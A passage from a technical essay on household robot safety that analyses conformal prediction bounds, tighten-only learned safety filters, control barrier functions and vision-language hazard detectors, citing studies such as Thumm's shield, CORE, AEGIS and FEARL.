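Thumm and colleagues tested the system on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movement. Their prediction sets had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the ISO 13855 model. If each set is a sphere, the median radius falls from about 55 cm to 28 cm, so the arm can come about 27 cm closer to a joint. The ratio of volumes makes this gain look larger than it is.

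The table compares four ways of drawing the sets. The last column gives an upper bound on PFH_D with 99.999% confidence.

| Method | Median volume | Volume exceeded by 5% of sets | Joint positions outside their set | Dangerous failures in simulation | PFH_D at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 motion model | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
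| Conformal, one threshold | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The uncalibrated version uses the network's uncertainty estimates without correcting them and assumes that the network's errors follow a bell curve. Its bound is equivalent to a dangerous failure every 62 hours, so calibration is essential.

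The main version gains 27 cm by raising the PFH_D bound almost to 10⁻⁶, the upper limit for PL d. That bound is about six times higher than the ISO 13855 model's.

The version with one threshold is harder to reconcile with the view that a learned layer should only ever tighten limits. Its sets are more cautious because they have to contain all 13 joints at all ten instants together. In the median case they are still 40% smaller than those of the ISO model, yet the bound on PFH_D is more than eight times lower. The bound can be lower because the sets become very large when the network is uncertain. The arm then gets less room than under the ISO model, although it usually gets more. This reduced the estimated risk on these data, but whether it would do so in a kitchen depends on how the test produced its numbers.

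### Four dangerous failures in 265 billion placements

Thumm and colleagues calculate PFH_D as

PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F),

where N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) is the probability that at least one joint leaves its set during a prediction, and P(D | F) is the probability that such an error leads to a contact that the shield had ruled out. One check every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000 an hour.

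P(F) is 1.3%, about 80 times the miss rate for a single joint position, because each prediction has 130 chances to fail. To estimate P(D | F), the researchers replayed the failed predictions in simulation, with the person at random positions and angles around a robot arm that was picking and placing objects. They did this 2.65 × 10¹¹ times and found four dangerous failures. At such a high confidence level, four dangerous failures are compatible with an expected count of about 21, which puts P(D | F) below roughly 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the same formula, a fifth dangerous failure would have raised the bound just above the PL d ceiling.

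The number of placements makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all reuse the same 436 failed predictions, each appearing about 600 million times in different places. The simulation covers the geometry of the robot's surroundings thoroughly but adds no new human movements. The movements come from one test subject, and the calibration data come from half the recordings of another. The 99.999% confidence covers sampling error under these conditions and does not extend to other people or rooms.

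Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the ISO model assumes this never happens. The filter makes the comparison fair, but it removes the sudden movements that are hardest to predict. For example, it would exclude a child running through a kitchen at 3 m/s.

The result also depends on how often the person is in the robot's path. In the simulation, somebody is always within 10 m of the robot but is in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. At 23 minutes an hour, the bound would rise to very roughly 10⁻⁵, well outside PL d. The calculation may also count exposure twice, as the previous section explains.

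### One person, one channel

The system assumes that exactly one person is always present. If it detects nobody, it treats the image as abnormal input, so it can't establish that a kitchen is empty, as the example of the robot with the bread knife requires. Its calculation also doesn't bound the risk to a toddler who follows the tracked adult into the room. Thumm and colleagues leave the problem of people entering or exiting the workspace to future work.

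A monitor checks more generally for abnormal input, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This matters because a conformal guarantee does not apply to inputs that differ from the calibration data. The monitor scores how unusual each image and pose sequence is for the networks, and its thresholds flag about 10% of ordinary inputs.

Stopping the robot whenever the monitor flags an image would make the system useless. The motion network needs 50 valid poses in a row, so even if the monitor flagged only 5% of images at random, 92% of predictions would fail. Instead, the system fills the gap with the pose it predicted earlier and accepts new predictions again after three valid images. In the tests, this reduced invalid inputs by 24% and increased the average position error by 1.9%. The robot stops less often, but Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the conformal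 sets on reused predictions. They argue that an old prediction is more likely than an abnormal image to resemble the calibration data.

The tests of the monitor were fairly easy. It separated normal images from tiger images almost perfectly, and normal movements from movements with shuffled frames nearly as well. An adult crouching in a dark coat looks much more like the training data than a tiger does. In the PFH_D evaluation, the monitor removed only two of the 436 failed predictions and none of the four dangerous failures.

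Thumm and colleagues call their bound necessary but not sufficient for PL d, which also depends on how the hardware and software are built. Their system has a single channel, so one broken component could disable it, and it can't reach category 3 by itself. Its prediction errors also leave only 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the PL d allowance for faults in the cameras, computer and brakes, which is less than the 9 × 10⁻⁸ that the certified scanner in the section on factories would need by itself.

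The computation is also slow for this purpose. One prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop machine, and the monitor accounted for more than two-thirds of that time. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. When the researchers ran the system on a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not report how many trials they ran.

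### Seven minutes of video or 10,000 approaches

The guarantee requires calibration data and new data to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that reordering the data would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Successive video frames are not exchangeable. Thumm and colleagues' predictions use overlapping windows of 50 poses, and neighbouring windows share 49 of them. A manufacturer could collect 9,999 windows, the minimum for 99.99% coverage, by filming one person doing one task for less than seven minutes at 25 frames per second.

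The researchers correct for this overlap when they calculate the confidence limit on P(F), by counting the test data as fewer independent samples, but they make no similar correction to the calibration thresholds. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that split conformal prediction still works for some dependent data, but with coverage of 1 − ε − η, where η is a penalty for the dependence. A penalty of 0.001 hardly matters at 90% coverage, but at 99.99% it raises the permitted error rate from 0.01% to 0.11%.

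Ren and colleagues faced a similar problem when KnowNo had to plan several steps in a row, and they solved it by treating the whole task as one example. For a person walking up to a robot, each complete approach would be one example, and its score would be the worst error during that approach. Coverage of 99.99% would then require at least 9,999 separate approaches by people who resemble the members of the household.

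Differences between people matter too. In Thumm and colleagues' tests, 1.6 joint positions in 10,000 fell outside their sets, 60% more than the target of one in 10,000, even though both subjects came from the same dataset. An excess of this size is tolerable if the designer leaves a margin, but a laboratory and a family kitchen differ far more than two people in one dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the calibration scores have to be representative of the scores that will occur in use.

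### Coverage on average and coverage for a fallen person

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all situations, so a system can meet its target while doing much worse in a rare one. Suppose someone is lying on the floor in one moment out of 1,000, and the prediction sets miss that person 10% of the time but never miss anyone else. The overall error rate is one in 10,000, which meets a 99.99% coverage target.

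No refinement can fully remove this problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee coverage in every specific situation without assumptions about the data. When situations vary continuously, as poses and lighting do, any method with such a guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length. A robot using one would have to treat the person as possibly anywhere, so its arm would never move. Later work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), seeks weaker guarantees that still improve on coverage that holds only on average.

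A practical compromise is to calibrate separately for groups of situations, such as standing adults, children and people on the floor. Each group then needs its own 9,999 examples for 99.99% coverage. The robot also has to put each person in the right group, which it can't do if its model mistakes a fallen person for laundry.

### People who react to the robot

People change their movements when a robot comes near them, and may change them again when it speeds up. Relaxing a safety limit can therefore undermine the calibration it relies on. Thumm and colleagues' test cannot detect this effect because the simulation replays recorded movements, which do not respond to the robot.

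Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car driving near a pedestrian who moves away from it. Ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on a pedestrian who ignores the car, was meant to predict a region that contained the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs, but the actual share fell to nearly zero. The test was severe because the researchers deliberately used a predictor that left out the pedestrian's reaction. A pedestrian can also leave the predicted region without being hit. In a second simulation, small drones trained to avoid one another had no collisions under any of the methods compared.

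Their remedy is to change the robot's behaviour gradually. The robot starts with a margin large enough for any behaviour, collects data, recalculates the margin and then adds an allowance for the next change:

new margin = calibrated margin + β × (change in the robot's plan).

The factor β is an upper bound on how much people's paths can shift when the plan changes. In the car simulation, the margin settled about 44% above the one from ordinary calibration, and coverage stayed at 90%. The method works if engineers know β. They can calculate it for a simulated pedestrian, but it is hard to see how they would find a reliable value for a startled child.

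Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, have a robot make a plan, simulate how the crowd would react, recalculate its safety margins from those reactions and plan again. Their simulated people cooperate to avoid collisions, so the margins are reliable only if real people do the same. Huang and colleagues also point out that adaptive methods, which adjust the margins during operation, guarantee only that the average safety rate approaches its target over a long time. A robot that widens its margins after each mistake may eventually reach the target, but some of those mistakes could injure people.

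### Acting only on confident outputs

A gate would normally relax the safety limits only when the model is confident. Selecting cases this way weakens the conformal guarantee, even if the calibration data match the kitchen perfectly.

Suppose a person detector uses conformal prediction with 99% coverage. At each moment it outputs "empty", "person", or both if it can't rule out either. Over 10,000 moments, about 100 of these outputs may leave out the truth. An output with both answers always includes the truth, so the errors can occur only when the detector gives a single answer. If it outputs "empty" 1,000 times, all 100 errors could be among them. The gate, which raises the speed when the output is "empty", would then be wrong up to 10% of the times it does so, even though the detector meets its 99% target.

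KnowNo is open to the same objection. It acts without asking in about a third of the kitchen trials, and its guarantee permits errors in 15% of all trials, so up to 45% of its unaided actions could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Some permitted errors are harmless, because a person who is asked to choose and finds no correct option can halt the robot, but the guarantee counts these cases together with wrong actions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) accurately describes the method as bounding the risk of task failure without verifying individual actions. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a successor to KnowNo, trains the language model to produce smaller sets, so the robot makes more decisions alone under the same overall guarantee.

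Statisticians can correct for the selection problem by controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of wrong sets among those that somebody acts on. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) does this, and gives the example of a medical test in which patients with ambiguous results go for further examination and the guarantee has to hold for everyone else. If a gate acts only on the output "empty", the false coverage rate is the number a manufacturer would need, because it equals the expected value of q, the share of false "empty" outputs in the break-even rule from the first section.

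Correcting for this selection requires more data or allows fewer relaxations. An earlier procedure that Solomon and colleagues describe multiplies the permitted error rate by the share of cases selected. If the gate acts in a tenth of all moments, each set must meet a target ten times stricter, so an error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration examples instead of 9,999. Solomon and colleagues' own method selects more cases at the same error rate. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) has the same aim for genomics and drug discovery, where researchers screen thousands of candidates. Solomon and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent examples from a single distribution, but a robot watching one family through one camera does not have such examples.

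### The same mathematics as a warning

Feldman and colleagues use conformal prediction to add caution. A person watches a robot, in simulation or in reality, and stops it whenever its behaviour looks unsafe. The system stores the states where the robot was stopped and raises a warning when the robot comes close to one of them. Conformal prediction sets the distance that triggers a warning, so that the warnings catch a chosen share of future unsafe states. Because the calibration uses only unsafe states, the guarantee limits the share of unsafe states the warnings miss, however long the robot has run without incident. The method can work with as few as 25 unsafe examples, though by the counting rule above, that many can guarantee a catch rate of at most about 96%.

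A 96% rate would be useless for deciding when to raise a speed limit near people. But a warning with that rate could prevent most of the unsafe events that the person would have stopped, by slowing the robot or switching it to a backup controller. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which might not hold in a new kitchen. If the warning fails, though, the robot continues under its existing certified limits.

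## Semantic filters that may only add restrictions

A learned warning that fails is harmless to the certified limits only if the learned layer has no way to change them. Set notation makes this condition exact. Let C be the set of actions that the certified layer permits at a given moment, using only its own sensors, and let L be the set that the learned layer permits. Under tighten-only authority, the robot may take only the actions that belong to both:

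A = C ∩ L.

No error in the learned layer can then admit an action that the certified layer forbids. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the certified layer forbids an action a, so a is not in C.
2. Every member of C ∩ L is also a member of C, so a is not in A, whatever L contains.

In the kitchen, C might contain all arm speeds up to 250 mm/s. If the model fails to detect a child and sets a limit of 1,000 mm/s, the arm is still limited to 250 mm/s.

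The proof assumes that C does not depend on the model. If the certified layer calculates C from an obstacle map supplied by a trained model, a mistake in the map changes C, and the second line no longer guarantees safety. Only the learned layer can block harmful actions inside C, such as touching someone gently with a hot pan. C ∩ L may also be empty, in which case the robot still has to do something.

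### Control barrier functions

Most of the filters in this section turn their restrictions into motion with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

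Suppose an arm carries a cup of water towards a laptop and has to stay 10 cm away from it. If x is the distance to the laptop in centimetres, then h = x − 10. With α at 2 per second, the fastest permitted approach is 2h:

| Distance to the laptop | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm/s |
| 12 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm/s |

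If the planner commands 50 cm/s at a distance of 20 cm, the filter reduces the command to 20 cm/s. It does not change a command to move away. In general, the filter outputs the permitted command closest to the planner's.

A certified speed cap of 25 cm/s adds a second upper bound, and the arm has to obey the lower of the two. The cap is lower until the cup is 22.5 cm from the laptop, and the barrier's limit is lower after that. If the camera misses the laptop, the barrier disappears but the cap remains.

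The guarantee covers the mapped laptop, which may differ from the real one. If the map places the edge 15 cm too far away, the filter can let the cup travel 5 cm past the real edge while h stays positive. The example also assumes that the arm follows speed commands instantly and that the laptop does not move.

### A cup of water and a laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter of this kind for a real arm. It works in four steps:

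1. A depth camera records about 50 to 200 images of the scene from known positions. Software separates the objects, merges the views into a cloud of 3D points for each object, and gives each one the best-matching label from a fixed list.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object and of one object in the scene. It judges whether each of 12 spatial relationships, such as above, under or around, would be unsafe. It also judges whether the arm should take extra care near the object, and whether it may rotate what it holds. The system repeats the spatial questions and takes the majority answer.
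3. For "above the laptop", the software extends the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around them. The gripper has to stay outside this surface.
4. The filter finds the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy every barrier, 45 times a second. The barriers cover the forbidden zones, collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the arm with itself, and the joints' limits.

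When extra care is needed, the filter lowers the permitted approach speed. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced h² with h²/4 on the right-hand side of the barrier condition, so the arm could approach only a quarter as fast from the same distance. A dry sponge triggers none of these restrictions, so the arm may carry it straight over the laptop.

Brunke and colleagues steered the arm by remote control along 40 paths for each method. The table gives the average share of time the arm spent violating at least one constraint, for five of the eight combinations of scene and object.

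| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros show only that the controller obeyed the constraints it received, because breaking an omitted constraint would not count as a violation. To check whether the constraints were right, the researchers tested the language model on a separate set of more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99% of the needed constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were needed. When they asked for all constraints at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. At the higher rates, a kitchen that needs 100 constraints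 would get 99 of them and 66 unnecessary ones. The model may do worse in a new home, since the researchers adjusted the prompt until the model performed well enough on this set.

The filter also worked with trained policies in a real kitchen, where it kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people moving a bottle completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the restrictions did not slow them down.

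The language model in this design can only remove options. If it mistakes the laptop for a book, the cup may pass over the keyboard, but the collision barrier still keeps the arm from hitting the laptop. But the collision and semantic barriers are built from the same camera map, so an object that the segmentation software misses is absent from both. A hand that reaches in after the robot has built the map is also absent, because the experiments assumed static scenes. Protecting the hand would require a separate certified layer, such as the arm's own speed and force limits.

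### A model that also names the safe regions

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a larger role. Its system, CORE, guides a mobile robot through buildings and streets without a map. The model lists safe and unsafe regions from the camera image, using four operators. In a hospital corridor, it might list ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe. NEAR marks solid objects, and BETWEEN marks a gap closed off by, for example, a row of traffic cones.

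A segmentation model finds the matching pixels, and CORE combines them as

allowed region = (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ …) ∖ (U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ …),

where each S is a region the model listed as safe, each U is one it listed as unsafe, and ∖ means "without". CORE then projects the pixels onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells. A cell is open if at least half of the points recorded in it were safe, and the distance to the nearest boundary of the open area serves as the barrier function.

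The formula excludes any region that the model does not list as safe, so an unfamiliar object isn't treated as floor just because the model omits it. But the set of allowed positions grows whenever the model lists another region as safe. In one simulated run, the model listed the floor as safe and a bin and a table as unsafe, but missed a plainly visible wet floor sign. The robot was therefore allowed onto the wet floor around the sign.

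Later images correct such a mistake slowly. If three images mark a cell as safe and a fourth marks it as unsafe, each with the same number of points, the estimate is 75% safe and the cell stays open. Ravichandran and colleagues report failures in which the model produced the right constraints only after the robot needed them.

In simulation, CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe movements and completed 29 of 30 safe ones. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none, and a version whose language model wrote the rules before the robot set out prevented five. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and 13 of 15 safe ones. These results are good evidence that live scene understanding prevents errors that geometry alone can't.

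The guarantee is much weaker than a certified limit. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that the robot has at most a 10% probability of entering an unsafe region during a trip. Their model listed the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of 100 test images, but the calculation assumes a more cautious 75%. The robot moves at 0.35 m/s and the model responds about every three seconds, so it checks for a hazard three times while the robot covers 4 metres. If misses were independent, the model would miss the hazard all three times with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. The bound also includes an allowance for hazards detected late.

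Two of these inputs are optimistic. The model's measured response time averaged 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two looks, and the chance that both fail is already 0.25², or about 6%. The calculation also assumes that no setting defeats the model every time. Ravichandran and colleagues set aside a third of the permitted risk for such settings in the main text but none in the appendix calculation, which they acknowledge is not conservative. If the model failed completely in a quarter of settings, the guarantee would fall to 75% of trips.

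Suppose the household robot rolls along a landing with a staircase 3 metres ahead. A certified drop sensor permits positions up to 2.8 metres, but the vision-language model mistakes the carpeted stairs for floor and labels everything up to 5 metres as safe. If the robot is restricted to the intersection of the two ranges, it stops at 2.8 metres. In CORE as published, the model's labels also determine which obstacles the robot avoids, and no independent layer limits them, so a robot built that way would drive down the stairs.

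### Where the safety decision is made

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a safety filter that, like CompliantVLA-adaptor, works on top of vision-language-action models. A vision-language model names the single most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the obstacle in the image, and software fits one ellipsoid around its 3D points and another around the gripper. A control barrier function then keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

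The mathematics guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified, located and enclosed it correctly. In 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the way, AEGIS avoided every collision in 69%, compared with 17% for the same robot model without it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the model named the wrong obstacle, the detector found the wrong place, or the software discarded too many points. To remove stray measurements, the software drops the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which on a frying pan might well include the end of the handle. The barrier also covers only the gripper, and the rest of the arm sometimes hit things.

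AEGIS guards against one object at a time, so the critical decision is which object to guard against, and the model makes it before AEGIS computes a barrier. If a hand and a milk carton are both near the gripper and the model selects the carton, there is no barrier around the hand.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, put the decision at the other end. In their design, FEARL, a large model condenses the image and instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A second network, with only two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from simple sensors, such as laser distances, and picks the action. This network is small enough for software to check before the robot runs. The property to verify has the form

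if s is in R, then for every context z, the chosen action is not in the unsafe set for R,

where s is the sensor reading, R a range of readings such as "obstacle close ahead", and z the large model's output. The words "for every context" do the same work as the intersection in the two-line proof. The large model can influence which safe action the robot takes, but a hallucination can't make the small network drive forward into an obstacle that the laser has measured.

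The check succeeded for 79% to 99% of the possible inputs, depending on the environment. It is statistical, with a target of at most 0.5% undetected violations within the verified region. For the remaining inputs, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions. Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations in simulation with the shield on. A real robot had no collisions in 18 trips with the shield on, and a 28% collision rate with it off. Eighteen trips without a collision are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

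| System | What the large model determines | What remains if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues' filter | Extra forbidden zones, caution and tilt | Collision barriers from the same camera map |
| CORE | Which regions are open and which are closed | No independent boundary |
| AEGIS | Which one obstacle to avoid | No barrier around the other objects |
| FEARL | A context that influences the choice of action | A verified small network and a shield, both using simple sensors |

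FEARL comes closest to a certified layer, though the check covers a network's behaviour and not the failure rate of the laser or the computer. It gets this close by leaving out everything that simple sensors can't measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass near the edge of a table, which their system can't treat as a hazard. Brunke and colleagues' filter could handle the glass, so a home robot would benefit from having both.

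### How often models miss a hazard

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models on whether they could detect a robot arm violating a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". Each model classified 250 scenes with a violation and 250 without, using two camera views. Touching, tilting or moving the named object counted as a violation.

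| Model | Violations caught | Harmless scenes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

The most accurate model missed 44% of violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught most violations but also raised an alarm in nearly two-thirds of the harmless scenes. Four of the eleven models caught fewer than 2% of violations because they classified almost every scene as harmless.

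These scenes showed violations that had already happened, and predicting one should be harder. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on 34,912 labelled frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots, indoors and in outdoor crowds. Three models classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the best classifier overall, but InternVL was better at warning early in several configurations. Farooq and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can support early safety monitoring, and that the choice depends on whether accuracy or timing matters more. A manufacturer that picks a model by accuracy may therefore get one that detects danger too late for the robot to brake.

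GPT-4o scored 99% in Brunke and colleagues' test, but that task was much easier than this one. The model received the objects' names as text and needed only the common-sense knowledge that water damages laptops. Tabbara and colleagues' models had to judge from pictures whether a gripper had disturbed a bottle. The comparison suggests that current models have the common sense they need but are much less reliable at perceiving what is happening.

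As an added restriction, even a detector that catches only 56% of hazards could prevent about half of the accidents that the certified layer does not cover, if it responds in time.

### Needless restrictions

An owner may turn off a filter that restricts the robot too often. Suppose Gemini's false-alarm rate of 4.8% carried over to a kitchen and the robot checked once a second. In an hour with no hazards, it would raise about 173 false alarms, though many would come in clusters. If one moment in 1,000 were hazardous, only about one alarm in 86 would be real. Few people would tolerate that for long, just as the conveyor company in the section on factories did not tolerate its malfunctioning light curtain.

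Learned filters can also stop a robot from completing its task. Tabbara and colleagues trained their own filter to enforce rules phrased like spoken instructions, using camera images, and tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task. When the arm had to place a block, the filter cut collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but success fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe a surface, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. In the block task, giving the filter the exact positions of all objects left the collision rate at 46%, so inaccurate perception was not the filter's only problem.

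Most restrictions don't have to stop the robot. A mistaken rule to keep away from the space above a book makes the robot take a detour, and the people in Brunke and colleagues' user study took such detours without losing time. Trained policies handle detours less well. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusual heights, after which it behaved erratically. AEGIS raised the average success rate from 58% to 68%, because collisions had often ruined the task, but on the longest tasks it lowered success from 54% to 46%. In FEARL, the shield replaced only 1.1% of one policy's actions, yet success fell from 80% to 68%. Training the policy together with its filter would probably help.

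Tighten-only authority also limits the damage when an owner turns the learned layer off. The set of permitted actions goes back to C, so the certified speed and force limits remain, but the owner loses the protection against spills and burns. This works only if the switch for the learned layer does not affect the certified layer.

### When no action is left

Restrictions can also contradict one another. Suppose the map updates while the cup is already 5 cm inside the laptop's margin, so h is −5 cm. The barrier condition in the example above then requires the arm to retreat at 10 cm/s or more. If a person has stepped up behind the arm and a second barrier forbids any retreat, no speed satisfies both conditions, and even standing still violates the first.

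Ravichandran and colleagues avoid this case in CORE by assuming that an update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe, so a command of zero speed is always valid. People and pets can easily break this assumption. Brunke and colleagues instead soften one rule, so that their filter penalises tilting the cup but does not forbid it. This makes a dead end less likely, and the penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%. Softening the rule is reasonable for a cup of water but much less so for a pan of hot oil.

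A third approach lets the learned layer withdraw restrictions. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a library of written safety rules and train a small model to select those that apply to the task and scene. A second model, the inspector, checks the resulting plan. If the plan fails, the inspector revises the list of rules, removing some and adding others, and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help.

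Under tighten-only authority, the learned layer may freely remove restrictions that it added itself, because the proof holds for any L, including one that the model enlarged a second ago. It must never remove a certified restriction. A shared library is a problem because it may hold both a rule about knives near hands and a rule about cups near books, and the inspector can remove either. Wu and colleagues' system also learns from these corrections during use. Once a second model has approved a correction, the removed rules become examples of rules that did not apply. If both models make the same mistake, the system becomes more likely to repeat it. A rule that has to hold in every scene therefore belongs in the certified layer.

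The certified layer also needs a fallback action b that the learned layer can't remove. The permitted set then becomes

A = C ∩ (L ∪ {b}).

In most machines, b is a stop. As long as b is in C, this set is never empty and every member is in C, so the two-line proof still holds.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be the wrong fallback for an arm holding a hot pan, because of the burns and spills described in the section on contact limits. It can also leave a hazard in place. A 2 kW hob can heat a kilogram of oil by up to about 1 °C a second, so an arm that freezes for three minutes with the pan on the hob could let the oil get up to 180 °C hotter.

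Using less force is no safer in general. Suppose two fingers grip a 2 kg pan, and the friction coefficient between finger and handle is 0.5. Ignoring the twisting load, each finger has to press with at least

(2 × 9.8) / (2 × 0.5) = 19.6 N.

If a learned layer detects a person and lowers the cap on grip force to 15 N, the robot drops the pan. The same problem arises when a robot helps an older person out of a chair, because cutting its force while the person is half standing may cause a fall.

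These cases do not contradict the proof. The certified force limit always allowed the robot to drop the pan, so the fault lies in how engineers defined C. Tightening a limit means removing actions from the set, which isn't always the same as lowering a number. While a load sensor detects a pan in the gripper, the certified set for grip force could run from 25 to 60 N. The learned layer may narrow this range from either side. If it allows only 15 N, the intersection is empty, and the fallback keeps the grip within the certified range.

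For the pan, b should be a manoeuvre engineers have approved in advance. The arm might keep its grip, back away slowly from the point of contact, lower the pan onto a heatproof spot and switch off the hob. Simple sensors can support most of this. Wrist force indicates contact, a temperature probe identifies a hot pan, and joint angles give the path back.

The robot has to be able to complete the manoeuvre from wherever it is. Thumm and colleagues' shield, described in the section on conformal prediction, lets an arm take a step only after checking that the arm could still brake afterwards. A kitchen version would check that the arm could still set the pan down. If the counter is full, the check fails before the robot picks up the pan, which is better than refusing halfway across the room.

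This reply works less well when the right manoeuvre depends on the scene. Backing away helps the person the pan is touching but may burn a child standing behind the arm. A learned layer might locate the child where a home robot's certified sensors often can't. It could choose between retreating and lifting, but only if either manoeuvre would be tolerable as the wrong choice, the same condition that applied to pre-approved modes in factories. Some situations have no such pair of manoeuvres, and the manufacturer has to keep the robot out of them, for example by not letting it carry hot oil when people are nearby.

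### How wide to make the certified set

Tighten-only authority can seem to condemn a robot to its slowest settings. One reply is to make C wide enough for the whole task and let the learned layer narrow it when people are near. Two robots show the difficulty:

| Design | Speed when the model misses a person | Speed when the model crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cap of 250 mm/s, which the model may raise to 1,000 | 1,000 mm/s | 250 mm/s |
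| Certified cap of 1,000 mm/s, which the model may lower to 250 | 1,000 mm/s | 1,000 mm/s |

The second design follows the tighten-only rule, but the arm still moves just as fast near a person the model misses. The danger is even greater when the model crashes, unless a separate monitor detects the crash and slows the robot. The rule protects people only if C would be acceptable with the learned layer switched off.

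Many household jobs pass this test, such as carrying dry goods at low speed or scrubbing a pan under a certified force cap, with or without learned stiffness control. A semantic filter then handles hazards that the certified layer can't represent, such as water held above a laptop.

Engineers can also let C widen when certified sensors justify it, as when the forklift switches fields or a depth sensor measures the space around an arm as empty. The learned layer would still only narrow the set the sensors allowed.

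Slicing bread fails the test because a certified set that lets the arm saw with a bare blade also lets it saw into a hand that the model failed to detect, and no restriction from the same model can protect that hand.

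## A person unlocks the dangerous task

A manufacturer could leave the decision about the bare blade to a person. The robot would keep its limits by default, and an authorized person would lift one of them for a particular job. Factories have worked this way for decades. In homes, the closest case is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X that lets a remote human operator take over chores it can't do alone.

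### What NEO may not do

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the company's home robot, NEO, can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania adds that 1X blocks cooking completely at first. In *Neo Cooking with Nick*, an earlier post on 1X's website, Sleeper (2024) explained that NEO would not cook for its first users because it should gain experience with safer tasks before handling sharp or hot objects.

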